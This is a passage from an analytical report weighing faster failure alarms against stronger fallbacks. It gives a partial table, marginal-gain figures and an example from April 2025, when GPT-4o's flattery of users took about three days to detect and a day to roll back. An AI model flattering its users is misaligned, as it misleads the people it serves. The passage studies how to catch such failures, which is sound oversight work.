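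|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 0.20 | −0.94 |
| None | 20 weeks | 0.23 | −0.66 |
| 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.39 | 0.92 |

Immediate detection is not enough to make the alarm worth obeying here, whereas training staff in half the time is.

Further effort should therefore usually go to the fallback if it is weak, expensive or slow to start. The formula gives only the gains, so planners still have to compare them with what each improvement costs. In the social case, raising the avertable share by one percentage point adds 0.095 and cutting the cost of switching by 1 adds 0.14, while catching one more failure in every hundred adds only 0.01. Cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 0.18, so it should come first if it is cheap, but the rate can fall by only five points.

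Faster alarms deserve priority when the fallback is already strong and quick and most of the loss comes from not noticing the failure. OpenAI was close to this position in April 2025, when it took about three days to see that something was wrong with GPT-4o and about a day to restore the earlier version. A test for flattery would have spared users more harm than a faster rollback.
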